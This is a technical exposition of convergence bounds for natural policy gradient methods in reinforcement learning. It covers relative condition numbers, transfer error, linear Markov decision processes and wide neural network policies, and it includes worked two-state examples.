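The improvement depends on the pointwise assumption. Amortila and colleagues note that if the class is accurate only on average over the training distribution, no method that returns a member of the class can avoid the amplification. Corollary 6.1 assumes this kind of average accuracy. In the two-state problem, even the weight chosen with full knowledge of the target has an error of 0.375, about four times $\epsilon_{\rm approx}$, so a better regression could reduce the error by at most 0.08.

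### Why κ can always be at most the number of features

The density ratio depends on the comparator, which the algorithm does not know, and it can grow with the number of states. For $\kappa$, a single starting distribution works for every comparator. Agarwal and colleagues construct it for any compact feature set from the smallest ellipsoid around the feature vectors, using a geometric theorem that John proved in 1948.

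Consider all ellipsoids centred at the origin that contain every feature vector, and take the one with the smallest volume. A linear change of coordinates turns it into the unit ball and leaves $\kappa$ unchanged, since $\kappa$ is a supremum over all directions $w$. Some feature vectors $u_1,\dots,u_m$ touch the surface of the ball. They must constrain it in every direction, because otherwise one could squeeze the ellipsoid along an unconstrained direction and reduce its volume. John's theorem makes this precise: there are positive weights $c_i$ that sum to 1 and satisfy

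$$\sum_i c_i\,u_iu_i^\top=\frac1d\,I.$$

Let $\nu$ be the distribution that selects a state-action pair with feature vector $u_i$ with probability $c_i$. Then $\mathbb E_\nu[(w\cdot\phi)^2]=\|w\|^2/d$ for every $w$. Every feature vector lies in the unit ball, so $\mathbb E_{\nu^\star}[(w\cdot\phi)^2]\le\|w\|^2$ for any target distribution $\nu^\star$. The expectation under $\nu^\star$ is therefore at most $d$ times the expectation under $\nu$.

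This distribution needs at most $d^2$ state-action pairs, and computing it requires only the features, not the transition probabilities, the rewards or the comparator. With 50 features and a million states, it uses at most 2,500 pairs and guarantees $\kappa\le50$. The construction is also why $\nu$ is a distribution over the first state and action, not just the first state. It assumes that runs can start from the chosen pairs, which many applications do not allow.

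A small $\kappa$ does not help with approximation error. Because $\nu$ puts weight on only a few pairs, the density ratio is infinite whenever the target includes any other pair, and Corollary 6.1 then gives no guarantee. In the two-state problem, the smallest interval centred at zero that contains the feature values 0 and 1 is $[-1,1]$. Only the value 1 touches its edge, so $\nu$ may always start with $a_1$ in $x$, which gives $\kappa=\tfrac12$. The weight $w=1$ then fits the data perfectly and $\epsilon_{\rm approx}$ is zero, but the transfer error is 0.5. Theorem 6.1 still applies, but its floor depends on a quantity that cannot be determined from the training data.

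### The bound for NPG and smooth policy classes

Theorem 6.2 of Agarwal and colleagues covers NPG with any class for which $\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is $\beta$-smooth in $\theta$, including suitable neural policies. The definitions of $\epsilon_{\rm stat}$ and $\epsilon_{\rm bias}$ carry over with the squared error of the advantage fit, and the target distribution now uses the comparator's own actions instead of uniform ones. With a uniform initial policy and step size $\sqrt{2\log|\mathcal A|/(\beta W^2T)}$,

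$$\mathbb E\Big[\min_{t<T}\big\{V^{\pi^\star}(\rho)-V^{(t)}(\rho)\big\}\Big]\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\bigg(W\sqrt{2\beta\log|\mathcal A|/T}+\sqrt{\kappa\,\epsilon_{\rm stat}/(1-\gamma)}+\sqrt{\epsilon_{\rm bias}}\bigg).$$

The factor $2\sqrt{|\mathcal A|}$ in the Q-NPG bound does not appear in the NPG bound. The Q-NPG proof had to turn errors in action values into errors in advantages, which brought in the current policy's actions as well as the comparator's. NPG fits the advantages directly, so the bias part is a single average over the comparator's actions.

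In exchange, $\kappa$ now depends on the path of the iterates. For a log-linear policy, Q-NPG uses the fixed features $\phi_{s,a}$, so $\kappa$ can be computed once before training. NPG uses the centred features $\bar\phi_{s,a}$, which subtract the current policy's average and so change with every update. The theorem therefore has to assume that the expected relative condition number is at most $\kappa$ at each iteration. Because the relative condition number is now random, the bound on excess risk must also hold conditionally on the current parameters.

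The single feature shows how large the difference can be. Let every run start with $a_1$, as the ellipsoid construction recommends, and let the comparator always play $a_2$. If the current policy plays $a_1$ with probability $p$, the centred feature is $1-p$ for $a_1$ and $-p$ for $a_2$, so for NPG

$$\kappa=\frac{p^2}{(1-p)^2}.$$

This is 1 at $p=0.5$, 81 at $p=0.9$ and 9,801 at $p=0.99$, while the $\kappa$ of Q-NPG stays at ½. When the policy plays $a_1$ almost always, the average that NPG subtracts nearly equals the feature of $a_1$, so starting with $a_1$ provides almost no information about the weight. A uniform first action keeps NPG's $\kappa$ below 2 here. For many features, no construction like the ellipsoid works for all the policies a run might produce. Q-NPG has the same difficulty with neural policies, because its features also change during training.

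The transfer error of NPG also changes during training. On the original two-state problem, with the 0.9 and 0.1 training mixture and uniform actions, the best weight for the advantage fit is 0.8 at every update. The transfer error is 0.41 at the uniform policy and rises toward 1.62 as $p$ goes to 1. The corresponding floors are 0.64 and 1.27, while the true gap is 0.5. Theorem 6.2 is informative at the start of this run, but the bound becomes vacuous again over a long run because $\epsilon_{\rm bias}$ has to cover every update.

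In *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) extend this split to constrained problems, in which the policy must also keep a second expected total, the utility, above a threshold. Their 2020 analysis used the classical compatible approximation error, which they describe as "often challenging to control in modern machine learning". The 2023 paper replaces it with estimation and transfer error and shows that the optimality gap and the constraint violation both shrink like $1/\sqrt T$, up to an error due to the policy class.

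The convergence analysis in *Rank-1 Approximation of Inverse Fisher for Natural Policy Gradients* (2026) also relies on a bounded transfer error, on the grounds that this error is zero for the softmax parametrisation and very small for dense neural policies. The first claim is true of a tabular softmax but not of every softmax policy, since the policy in the two-state problem is a softmax policy with nonzero transfer error.

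### Comparison with approximate dynamic programming

Older theory for large problems covered approximate versions of value iteration and policy iteration. Agarwal and colleagues compare its guarantees with their own, dropping constants and assuming two actions.

| Method | Bound on the gap after $T$ updates |
|---|---|
| Approximate value or policy iteration | $\dfrac{\epsilon_\infty+\gamma^T}{(1-\gamma)^2}$ |
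| Approximate policy iteration with concentrability | $\dfrac{C\,\epsilon_1+\gamma^T}{(1-\gamma)^2}$ |
| Conservative policy iteration | $\dfrac{D\,\epsilon_1}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\dfrac{1}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt T}$ |
| Natural policy gradient | $\sqrt{\dfrac{\kappa\,\epsilon_{\rm stat}+D\,\epsilon_{\rm approx}}{(1-\gamma)^3}}+\dfrac{1}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt T}$ |

Here $\epsilon_\infty$ is the largest error in the estimated values over all state-action pairs, and $\epsilon_1$ is the average absolute error on the training distribution. Standard guarantees for regression and classification limit the average error, so they do not control a bound stated in terms of $\epsilon_\infty$.

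When error is averaged over the training distribution, a bound needs a coefficient to relate that distribution to the states that matter. The concentrability coefficient $C$ and the mismatch coefficient $D$ differ in which states those are. *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (Scherrer, 2014) defines concentrability through constants $c(1),c(2),\dots$, where $c(i)$ is the smallest number such that, for every sequence of $i$ deterministic policies, the probability of being in any state after $i$ steps is at most $c(i)$ times that state's training probability. Concentrability coefficients are discounted averages of these constants, whereas $D$ involves only the optimal policy's state visits.

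The difference can be very large. Suppose that there are two actions and every sequence of actions leads to its own state. After 20 steps there are $2^{20}$ possible states, and for each one some sequence of policies reaches it with certainty. Any training distribution gives at least one of these states a probability of $2^{-20}$ or less, so $c(20)$ is at least $2^{20}$, or about a million. The optimal policy passes through only one of them, and $D=1$ if the training distribution matches the distribution of states it visits. Scherrer proves that $D$ is finite whenever any of the concentrability coefficients is and that the converse fails, so the guarantee of conservative policy iteration can be arbitrarily better than that of plain approximate policy iteration. *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2013) adds that $D$ has a practical advantage,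 because an expert in the application may have a rough idea of where a good policy spends its time.

Conservative policy iteration has a better coefficient than approximate policy iteration but makes slower progress. Its guarantee may require on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ iterations, where $\epsilon$ is the error of each approximate improvement step, while approximate policy iteration needs on the order of $\log(1/\epsilon)$. Scherrer's infinite-horizon version of Policy Search by Dynamic Programming, which builds a policy that changes from step to step, achieves nearly the same guarantee as the conservative method in about $\log(1/\epsilon)$ iterations. Like the conservative method, it has to store every policy it produces.

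In the NPG bound, the coefficient $D$ multiplies only the approximation error, whereas in the older bounds $C$ or $D$ multiplies $\epsilon_1$, which combines approximation and estimation error. If the features represent every policy's action values exactly, the NPG bound contains only $\kappa\,\epsilon_{\rm stat}$ and no density ratio. Agarwal and colleagues suspected that conservative policy iteration and its relatives would allow a similar separation of the two errors, but left the question open.

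When approximation error dominates, neither form of bound is always tighter. The NPG bound multiplies the root mean square error by $\sqrt D$, while the conservative method's bound multiplies the mean absolute error by $D$. The root mean square error is never smaller than the mean absolute error, so the smaller factor doesn't guarantee a smaller product. In the two-state problem, the fit has a mean absolute error of 0.14 and a root mean square error of 0.31. With $D=5$, the products are nearly equal, at $5\times0.14=0.70$ for the conservative method and $\sqrt5\times0.31\approx0.69$ for NPG.

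### A return to the worst-case error in 2026

The 2026 analysis by Nanda and Chen, which treats NPG as a smoothed form of policy iteration, extends to log-linear policies and goes back to a worst-case error. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest difference between fitted and true action values over all state-action pairs and all updates. With step sizes that grow geometrically at a rate set by a parameter $\beta$ between 0 and 1 (a different quantity from the smoothness constant in Theorem 6.2), the $k$-th policy satisfies, from every starting state,

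$$V^\star(s)-V^{(k)}(s)\le\big(1-\beta(1-\gamma)\big)^{k-1}\Big(\gamma\max_{s'}\big\{V^\star(s')-V^{(0)}(s')\big\}+1\Big)+\frac{2\epsilon}{\beta(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The bound contains neither $\kappa$ nor a mismatch coefficient. It holds for the last policy instead of the best one, and the optimisation term shrinks geometrically instead of like $1/\sqrt T$. In the proof, each update lowers the action values by at most $2\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Discounting shrinks the distance to the optimum at each step, but errors of this size accumulate and contribute the second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

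Nanda and Chen call the result distribution-free and describe $\epsilon$ as analogous to $\epsilon_{\rm approx}$. The analogy is loose, because $\epsilon_{\rm approx}$ is an average over the data and $\epsilon$ is a maximum over all state-action pairs, including those the policy never visits. The algorithm fits its weights by least squares on the pairs the current policy visits, which does not limit the error on other pairs. The training distribution therefore affects the bound through the size of $\epsilon$. In the two-state problem, the prediction for $a_2$ in $y$ is 0 for any weight and the true value is 1, so $\epsilon$ is at least 1. The floor is then 4 for $\beta=\tfrac12$ and above 2 for every $\beta<1$, which is looser than the 1.91 from Theorem 6.1.

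The worst-case assumption also gives a smaller floor when used with the regret lemma. If every fitted action value is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, the bias part of $\mathrm{err}_t$ is at most $2\epsilon$, because it is a difference between two averages of the residual. With exact fits of bounded length and the lemma's small constant step size, the floor is $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.99$ this is $200\,\epsilon$, compared with $40,000\,\epsilon$ from the 2026 bound with $\beta=\tfrac12$. Growing step sizes make NPG behave more like policy iteration, and the floor in the 2026 bound has the same squared horizon as the classical bound for approximate policy iteration. Small steps average out the fitting errors of many updates, but they need on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ updates to reduce the optimisation term to $\varepsilon$.

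## Policy classes with zero approximation error

The error floor in the NPG bounds disappears if the fit can reproduce the advantages exactly at every state-action pair, because the residual then averages to zero under any distribution. Two weaker properties of a policy class are easy to confuse with this one.

- The class *contains an optimal policy*.
- The class is *closed under policy improvement*. For every policy $\pi$ in the class, it also contains a policy that plays, in every state, an action with the largest advantage under $\pi$.
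- The class has *zero compatible error*. For every policy in the class, the advantage is a linear function of that policy's scores.

Only zero compatible error removes the floor. The table counts a policy as a member if the class can come arbitrarily close to it.

| Class | Contains an optimal policy | Closed under improvement | Zero compatible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax of $\theta Q^\star$, two-state problem | yes | no | no |
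| One shared probability, same best action everywhere | yes | yes | no |
| Tabular softmax | yes | yes | yes |
| Log-linear, features of a linear Markov decision process | yes | yes | yes |

The class in the top row can be built for any problem by using the optimal policy's action value $Q^\star(s,a)$ as the only feature. As $\theta$ grows, the softmax of $\theta Q^\star$ approaches an optimal policy. In the two-state problem with actions L and R, the feature values are 3.7 and 4.0 in $s_L$ and 3.2 and 5.0 in $s_R$. At $\theta=0$ the policy is uniform, and R is worse than L by 0.3 in $s_L$ and better by 1.2 in $s_R$. A linear fit with weight $w$ predicts that R is better by $0.3w$ in $s_L$ and $1.8w$ in $s_R$. The first is correct only at $w=-1$ and the second only at $w=\tfrac23$, so no weight fits both states. The least-squares weight is 0.62, which leaves a mean squared error of 0.032.

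For the next row, let $\gamma=0$ and let the reward of $a_1$ exceed that of $a_2$ by 1 in state $x$ and by 0.5 in state $y$. A class that plays $a_1$ with the same probability in both states is closed, since the best response to any policy is to always play $a_1$. However, NPG fits the advantages with a single weight, which would have to be 1 in $x$ and 0.5 in $y$ to fit them exactly. If both states are visited equally often, the least-squares weight is 0.75, and the error at the uniform policy is about 0.016. NPG nevertheless raises the probability of $a_1$ at every update and approaches the optimal policy.

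For log-linear classes on finite problems, zero compatible error implies the other two properties. If $A^\pi(s,a)$ equals $w\cdot\phi_{s,a}$ up to a term that depends only on the state, the softmax of $c\,w\cdot\phi$ approaches a best response to $\pi$ as $c$ grows, so the class is closed under policy improvement. Repeated improvement therefore stays in the class and ends at an optimal policy.

### What closure guarantees

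Closure says nothing about how well the scores fit the advantages, but it can rule out bad stationary points. Bhandari and Russo prove this with an argument about single steps. Let

$$G_\pi(\pi')=\mathbb E_{s\sim d^\pi_\mu}\sum_a\pi'(a\mid s)\,A^\pi(s,a)$$

be the average gain from following $\pi'$ for one step and $\pi$ afterwards. By the policy gradient theorem, the gradient of the value at $\pi$ is $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the gradient of $G_\pi$ at $\pi'=\pi$.

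1. At a stationary point $\pi$ of the value, $\pi$ is therefore also a stationary point of $G_\pi$. Assume that $G_\pi$ has no suboptimal stationary points in the class, as happens when it is linear or concave in the parameters. Then $\pi$ maximises $G_\pi$ over the class, and the maximum is zero.
2. By closure, the class contains a policy that plays the best action in every state, so the average of $\max_aA^\pi(s,a)$ over $d^\pi_\mu$ is also zero.
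3. This maximum is never negative, and $d^\pi_\mu\ge(1-\gamma)\mu$. If $\mu$ gives every state positive probability, no action has a positive advantage anywhere, and $\pi$ is optimal.

Closed classes can be much smaller than the set of all policies. In linear-quadratic control, the best response to a linear policy is linear. When the task is to accept or reject a sequence of offers, the best response to any threshold rule is to accept an offer that exceeds the expected value of waiting, which is also a threshold rule. The theorem is of little use for softmax policies without regularisation, because their optimum usually lies at infinite parameters and there is no stationary point to characterise.

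If the class is only approximately closed, the gap at a stationary point is at most $D\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $D$ is the distribution mismatch coefficient. Here $\epsilon$ is the amount by which the best one-step gain in the class falls short of the best gain over all policies. At "always L" in the shared-parameter class, $\epsilon$ is 0.048 and the bound is 2.64, the same as the bound from gradient domination.

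Containing an optimal policy is enough when the problem lasts a fixed number of steps, the policy has separate parameters for each step, and runs may start at any step. A policy at a stationary point must then act optimally at the last step. Its decision at the step before is therefore followed by optimal play, so that decision must also be optimal, and so on back to the start. Bhandari and Russo apply this to inventory control, where an optimal policy orders up to a target level in each period. In the two-state problem, the same parameter governs every step, so the induction cannot begin. For problems without a fixed horizon, Sherman, Koren and Mansour (2025), in *Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Beyond Compatible Function Approximation*, replace closure with a strictly weaker condition on the gradient.

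### The tabular softmax

The tabular softmax class has zero compatible error whatever the rewards and transitions are. Setting the weights equal to the advantages fits the advantages exactly, because the scores subtract the weights' average under the policy in each state, and advantages average to zero by definition. The same argument works for any function that averages to zero under the policy in every state, so the scores span all such functions. They span no others, because each score component also averages to zero in every state.

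The space of these functions has $|\mathcal S|(|\mathcal A|-1)$ dimensions. With $\gamma=0$ and freely chosen rewards, the advantages can point in any direction of the space. A class with fewer than $|\mathcal S|(|\mathcal A|-1)$ parameters can therefore have zero compatible error only on problems with special structure. (Very wide neural networks make the error small by having a great many parameters.)

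Exact representation does not remove the need for coverage. If the training data never include some state, its weights do not affect the loss, so the fit may set them to zero and predict zero action values there. The transfer error is then positive if the comparator visits that state. A finite relative condition number $\kappa$ rules this out, because any two weight vectors that fit the training data perfectly must then also make the same predictions on the comparator's data. Agarwal and colleagues list the tabular softmax as a case with $\epsilon_{\rm bias}=0$, which is correct under their assumption that $\kappa$ is finite.

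### Linear Markov decision processes

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, study a structure that gives zero error with few parameters. In a linear Markov decision process with $d$ known features, there are an unknown vector $\vartheta$ and $d$ unknown signed measures $m=(m_1,\dots,m_d)$ over states such that

$$r(s,a)=\phi_{s,a}\cdot\vartheta,\qquad P(s'\mid s,a)=\phi_{s,a}\cdot m(s').$$

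Substituting both into the definition of the action value proves that it is linear for every policy:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\phi_{s,a}\cdot w^\pi,\qquad w^\pi=\vartheta+\gamma\sum_{s'}V^\pi(s')\,m(s').$$

The policy affects $w^\pi$ through $V^\pi$ but does not affect the features. With these features, the log-linear class has zero compatible error, and Q-NPG can fit every action value it encounters.

The definition is easiest to picture when the features are non-negative and sum to one. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ then draws one of $d$ hidden outcomes with probabilities $\phi_{s,a}$, and the outcome determines the reward and the distribution of the next state. Each weight is the value of one outcome. A problem with a million states and two outcomes needs only two weights, even if the next-state distributions are arbitrary. The tabular case also fits the definition, with one feature for each state-action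 pair.

Because the transition probabilities sum to one, some fixed combination of the features equals 1 at every state-action pair. The features can therefore represent any constant, so the overall level of the action values does not distort the Q-NPG update here, as it can when the features cannot express that level.

Linearity of the optimal action value alone is a much weaker assumption than linear rewards and transitions, and *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Is Feasible for Linearly Realizable MDPs with Limited Revisiting* (2021) treats the two as separate families. The class built from $Q^\star$ shows why the weaker assumption is not enough for NPG. Linearity of $Q^\pi$ for every policy lies between the two. This is enough for NPG, which fits only the action values of its own policies. If $\gamma=0$, for instance, linear rewards suffice and the transitions can be anything. *Replicable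 Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) notes that linearity of every $Q^\pi$ would not be enough for its exploration algorithms, which work with functions outside the linear class.

Jin and colleagues concede that linear transitions could be a strong requirement in practice. They also prove a partial converse. Suppose there are finitely many states and each has two actions with different features. If, for every policy, applying the Bellman equation once to any linear function gives a linear function, then the transitions must be linear. This condition applies to all linear functions, including those that are not the action value of any policy.

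### The price in the weight bound

The bounds for NPG and Q-NPG assume that the weights have length at most $W$, and exact fits may need long weights. In the tabular case, $W$ can reach $\sqrt{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}/(1-\gamma)$, the length of a full table of values. In a linear Markov decision process, suppose that $\|\phi_{s,a}\|\le1$, $\|\vartheta\|\le\sqrt d$ and, for every bounded function $g$, $\|\sum_sg(s)\,m(s)\|\le\sqrt d\,\max_s|g(s)|$. The formula for $w^\pi$ then gives

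$$\|w^\pi\|\le\sqrt d+\frac{\gamma\sqrt d}{1-\gamma}=\frac{\sqrt d}{1-\gamma}.$$

Jin and colleagues state the last condition only for the total mass of $m$, where positive and negative parts can cancel. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) states it for every function $g$, up to a constant, and the bound requires this stronger version. Under the weaker one, two feature vectors that differ by 0.01 can lead to states whose values differ by nearly $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the weight along the difference between the vectors must then be about $100/(1-\gamma)$.

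A smaller $W$ makes the approximation error positive again. If the data cover all state-action pairs equally and $W$ is half the Euclidean norm of the action-value table, the best permitted fit is the table with every entry halved, and its mean squared error is a quarter of the mean squared action value.

The loss of the dimension-free rate comes from the smoothness step in the proof of the regret lemma. For a log-linear policy, one update satisfies

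$$\log\frac{\pi^{(t+1)}(a\mid s)}{\pi^{(t)}(a\mid s)}=\eta\,w\cdot\bar\phi_{s,a}-\log Z(s),\qquad \log Z(s)=\log\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi^{(t)}(\cdot\mid s)}\,e^{\eta\,w\cdot\bar\phi_{s,a}}.$$

The lemma replaces $\log Z(s)$ with the upper bound $\eta^2\beta W^2/2$. In the tabular case, $\log Z(s)$ depends only on the $|\mathcal A|$ weights for state $s$, but $W^2$ sums the squared weights of all states.

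A sharper estimate removes the bound's dependence on the number of states. Hoeffding's lemma for bounded random variables gives $\log Z(s)\le\eta^2R^2/8$, where $R$ is the range of the predicted action values within one state. When the fit is exact, $R\le1/(1-\gamma)$, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. The table compares the guarantees for 1,000 states, 10 actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and a target gap of 1, where values can reach 10.

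| Argument | Sufficient number of updates | With these numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Regret lemma with the full $W$ | $\dfrac{2\lvert\mathcal S\rvert\lvert\mathcal A\rvert\log\lvert\mathcal A\rvert}{(1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2}$ | 460 million |
| Regret lemma with the range $R$ | $\dfrac{\log\lvert\mathcal A\rvert}{2(1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2}$ | 11,500 |
| Exact tabular theorem | $\dfrac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon}$ | 200 |

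The remaining difference between 11,500 and 200 comes from the tabular proof's tighter bound on $\log Z$, which relies only on the multiplicative form of the update. With exact fits, the Q-NPG update in a linear Markov decision process also has this form, so it produces the same policies as tabular NPG and needs only 200 updates. The larger count is therefore due to the general proof rather than the algorithm. With sampled fits, the dependence on $W$ is harder to avoid, because $W$ also enters the bound on the excess risk.

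Later work obtained faster rates by increasing the step size geometrically. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (Xiao, 2022) proved that tabular NPG then converges linearly without regularisation. *Linear Convergence for Natural Policy Gradient with Log-linear Policy Parametrization* (Alfano and Rebeschini, 2022) extended this to log-linear policies, up to an error that depends on the bias, the estimation error and the conditioning of the features.

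### When the linear structure is only approximate

Suppose that a linear model predicts every reward to within $\zeta$ and every next-state distribution to within $\zeta$ in total absolute difference. Its weights then predict $Q^\pi$ at every pair to within

$$\epsilon_\infty=\zeta+\frac{\gamma\,\zeta}{1-\gamma}=\frac{\zeta}{1-\gamma}.$$

Jin and colleagues prove the corresponding bound of $2H\zeta$ for problems that last $H$ steps.

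Least squares need not find these weights. Call them $\bar w$, let $w_\star$ be the best fit on the current policy's data, and assume that $W$ is large enough to allow $\bar w$. The loss of $\bar w$ on those data is at most $\epsilon_\infty^2$, so the mean squared difference between the predictions of $\bar w$ and $w_\star$ is at most $\epsilon_\infty^2$ as well. Both predictions are linear, so moving to the comparator's data multiplies this difference by at most $\kappa/(1-\gamma)$. Adding the error of $\bar w$ itself gives

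$$\sqrt{\epsilon_{\rm bias}}\le\epsilon_\infty\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{1-\gamma}}\right).$$

The density ratio no longer appears because the error here is small at every state-action pair, not only on average. With a suitable starting distribution, $\kappa$ is at most $d$, so the error floor does not grow with the number of states.

The floor can still be large. With $\gamma=0.9$, ten actions and $\kappa=50$, a model error of $\zeta=0.0001$ gives a Q-NPG floor of about 1.5, when values can be at most 10. At $\zeta=0.001$ the floor exceeds 10, so the bound is vacuous. Jin and colleagues' own algorithm, which adds an exploration bonus to least-squares value iteration, also has a floor proportional to $\zeta$, of order $\zeta dH^2$ up to logarithmic factors. However, its guarantee does not require a favourable starting distribution.

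Since $\zeta$ is a maximum over all pairs, a problem that is exactly linear except in one state can still have a large $\zeta$. The transfer error then depends on how often the comparator visits that state, and the density ratio matters again.

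## Wide neural networks as policies

For finitely many state-action pairs, a neural network with enough parameters can fit any advantage function exactly, just as a table can. This follows from linear algebra. For continuous states, the standard argument is that the error shrinks toward zero as the network's width (the number of neurons in a hidden layer) grows.

### Exact fits in finite problems

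Let $n=|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|$ be the number of state-action pairs, and let $J$ be the matrix whose rows are the gradients $\nabla_\theta f_\theta(s,a)$ of the network's score, so that $Jw$ lists the predictions of Q-NPG. If the rows are linearly independent, $Jw=q$ has a solution for every table $q$ of $n$ numbers. NPG then also fits the advantages exactly, as it does with a tabular softmax.

The shortest solution and its length are

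$$w=J^\top K^{-1}q,\qquad \|w\|^2=q^\top K^{-1}q\le\frac{\|q\|^2}{\lambda_{\min}(K)},\qquad K=JJ^\top.$$

The tangent-kernel matrix $K$ contains the inner products of the gradients, which measure how much a gradient step on one state-action pair changes the score of another. Its smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}$ is positive exactly when the gradients are linearly independent. Action values are at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so a weight bound of $W=\sqrt{n/\lambda_{\min}}\,/(1-\gamma)$ suffices. For a tabular softmax, $K$ is the identity and the weight bound is the familiar $\sqrt{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}/(1-\gamma)$.

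For a network, $\lambda_{\min}$ can be much smaller. Suppose a very wide network has one hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLU), which output $\max(0,u)$, and only that layer's weights are trained. For two inputs of length 1 at angle $\varphi$, a fraction $(\pi-\varphi)/2\pi$ of the neurons are active for both, so their kernel entry is $\cos\varphi\,(\pi-\varphi)/2\pi$. At $\varphi=0.01$, the $2\times2$ matrix for the pair has 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.4984 off it, and its smaller eigenvalue is 0.0016. If the two inputs have action values 1 and 0, the shortest exact fit has length 17.6, compared with 1.4 for perpendicular inputs. The smallest eigenvalue of the full matrix is at most that of any such block, so one pair of nearly identical inputs is enough to make the general bound on $W$ large.

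The bound is a worst case, because the norm of the fit depends on the values the network has to fit. If both inputs at angle 0.01 have value 1, the smallest norm that fits them is 1.4. *On Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives the general formula. The squared norm of a function is the sum of its squared coefficients in the kernel's eigenfunctions, each divided by the corresponding eigenvalue. Functions that vary sharply between similar inputs have large coefficients where the eigenvalues are small, so their norms are large.

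Independence usually holds. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2026) cites a 2018 theorem of Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler that the infinite-width kernel of a network with at least one hidden layer is positive definite. For ReLU networks without bias terms, the kernel is positive definite if no two inputs lie on the same line through the origin. The network also needs at least as many parameters as the table has independent advantages, $|\mathcal S|(|\mathcal A|-1)$. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 20 input coordinates, that means at least 450 neurons.

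However, the gradients change as the network trains. With the step size from the regret lemma, the weights may move up to $\sqrt{2T\log|\mathcal A|/\beta}$ over $T$ updates, where $\beta$ is the smoothness constant. Independent gradients at initialisation therefore do not guarantee exact fits later in the run. The infinite-width analysis shows that the gradients hardly change when the network is very wide.

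### Why a wide network is nearly linear

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Policy Gradient Methods*, study policies whose score is a two-layer network times a scalar $\tau$, with

$$f_\theta(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^m b_r\max(0,\theta_r\cdot x).$$

Here $x$ is a unit vector that encodes a state-action pair, $m$ is the width, the signs $b_r=\pm1$ stay fixed, and the initial weights $\theta_r(0)$ are random vectors of length about 1. The algorithm keeps the weights within a distance $R$ of their initial values.

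The linearised network fixes each ReLU in its initial on-off state, which makes the output linear in $\theta$. The movement of neuron $r$ is $\delta_r=\theta_r-\theta_r(0)$.

1. The two networks differ only through neurons that have switched on or off for the input $x$. A switched neuron satisfies $|\theta_r\cdot x|\le\|\delta_r\|$, because the movement was enough to carry $\theta_r\cdot x$ across zero.
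2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared difference in outputs is at most $R^2/m$ times the number of switched neurons.
3. A neuron can switch only for inputs in a thin slab, where $|\theta_r(0)\cdot x|\le\|\delta_r\|$. Wang and colleagues assume that the probability of any such slab is at most proportional to its thickness. The expected number of switched neurons is then at most of order $\sum_r\|\delta_r\|\le R\sqrt m$.
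4. The mean squared difference between the network and its linearisation is therefore at most of order $R^3/\sqrt m$.

With $R=2$ and $m=10^6$ neurons, $R^3/\sqrt m$ is 0.008, and the root-mean-square movement of a neuron is at most 0.002. The output can still change by an amount of order $R$ because the effects of these small movements add up.

The linearised network is a log-linear class with random features, and the remaining question is whether it can represent the action values. Wang and colleagues assume that, for every policy $\pi$,

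$$Q^\pi(x)=f_{\theta(0)}(x)+\int\mathbf 1\{v\cdot x>0\}\;x\cdot\iota(v)\,d\mu(v),$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of the initial weights and every coordinate of the function $\iota$ is at most $R/\sqrt d$ in size, with $d$ the input dimension. To approximate the integral, the network sets $\delta_r=b_r\,\iota(\theta_r(0))/\sqrt m$. Its linearised output is then an average over $m$ random draws, with a mean squared error of order $R^2/m$, and the total movement is at most $R$ at any width. The approximation error goes to zero as $m$ grows because the assumption puts every target in the class.

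### Rates to a stationary point and to the optimum

Wang and colleagues' algorithms also train a second network, the critic, to estimate the current policy's action values, and use these estimates to update the policy network, the actor. Their guarantees for plain policy gradient and NPG show convergence of different quantities, with rates in the number of policy updates $T$.

| Method | Quantity | Rate | Sufficient width |
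|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | squared length of the projected gradient | $T^{-1/2}$ | order $T^8R^{18}$ |
| Plain gradient, with an extra condition | gap to the optimal policy | $T^{-1/4}$ | not specified |
| NPG | gap to the optimal policy | $T^{-1/2}$ | order $T^6R^{10}$ |

The NPG result also assumes that the current policy's data cover the optimal policy's states and actions, meaning that the ratio of their probabilities has a bounded second moment. The constant in the result is $\log|\mathcal A|/(1-\gamma)$, for values rescaled by $1-\gamma$.

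To get from a stationary point to the optimum, Wang and colleagues use a short argument. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy at a stationary point $\hat\theta$, let $\phi$ be the gradient of its network's score, and define

$$h(s,a)=\frac{d^{\star}(s)\,\pi^\star(a\mid s)}{d^{\hat\pi}(s)\,\hat\pi(a\mid s)}-\frac{d^\star(s)}{d^{\hat\pi}(s)}.$$

1. By the performance difference lemma, $1-\gamma$ times the gap is the average of $A^{\hat\pi}h$ over the data of $\hat\pi$. The second ratio contributes nothing, since advantages average to zero in each state.
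2. At a stationary point, no allowed $\theta$ has a positive first-order gain, so the average of $A^{\hat\pi}\,\phi\cdot(\theta-\hat\theta)$ is at most zero.
3. Subtracting this average shows that the gap is at most of the order of the root mean square of $h-\phi\cdot(\theta-\hat\theta)$, for whichever allowed $\theta$ makes it smallest.

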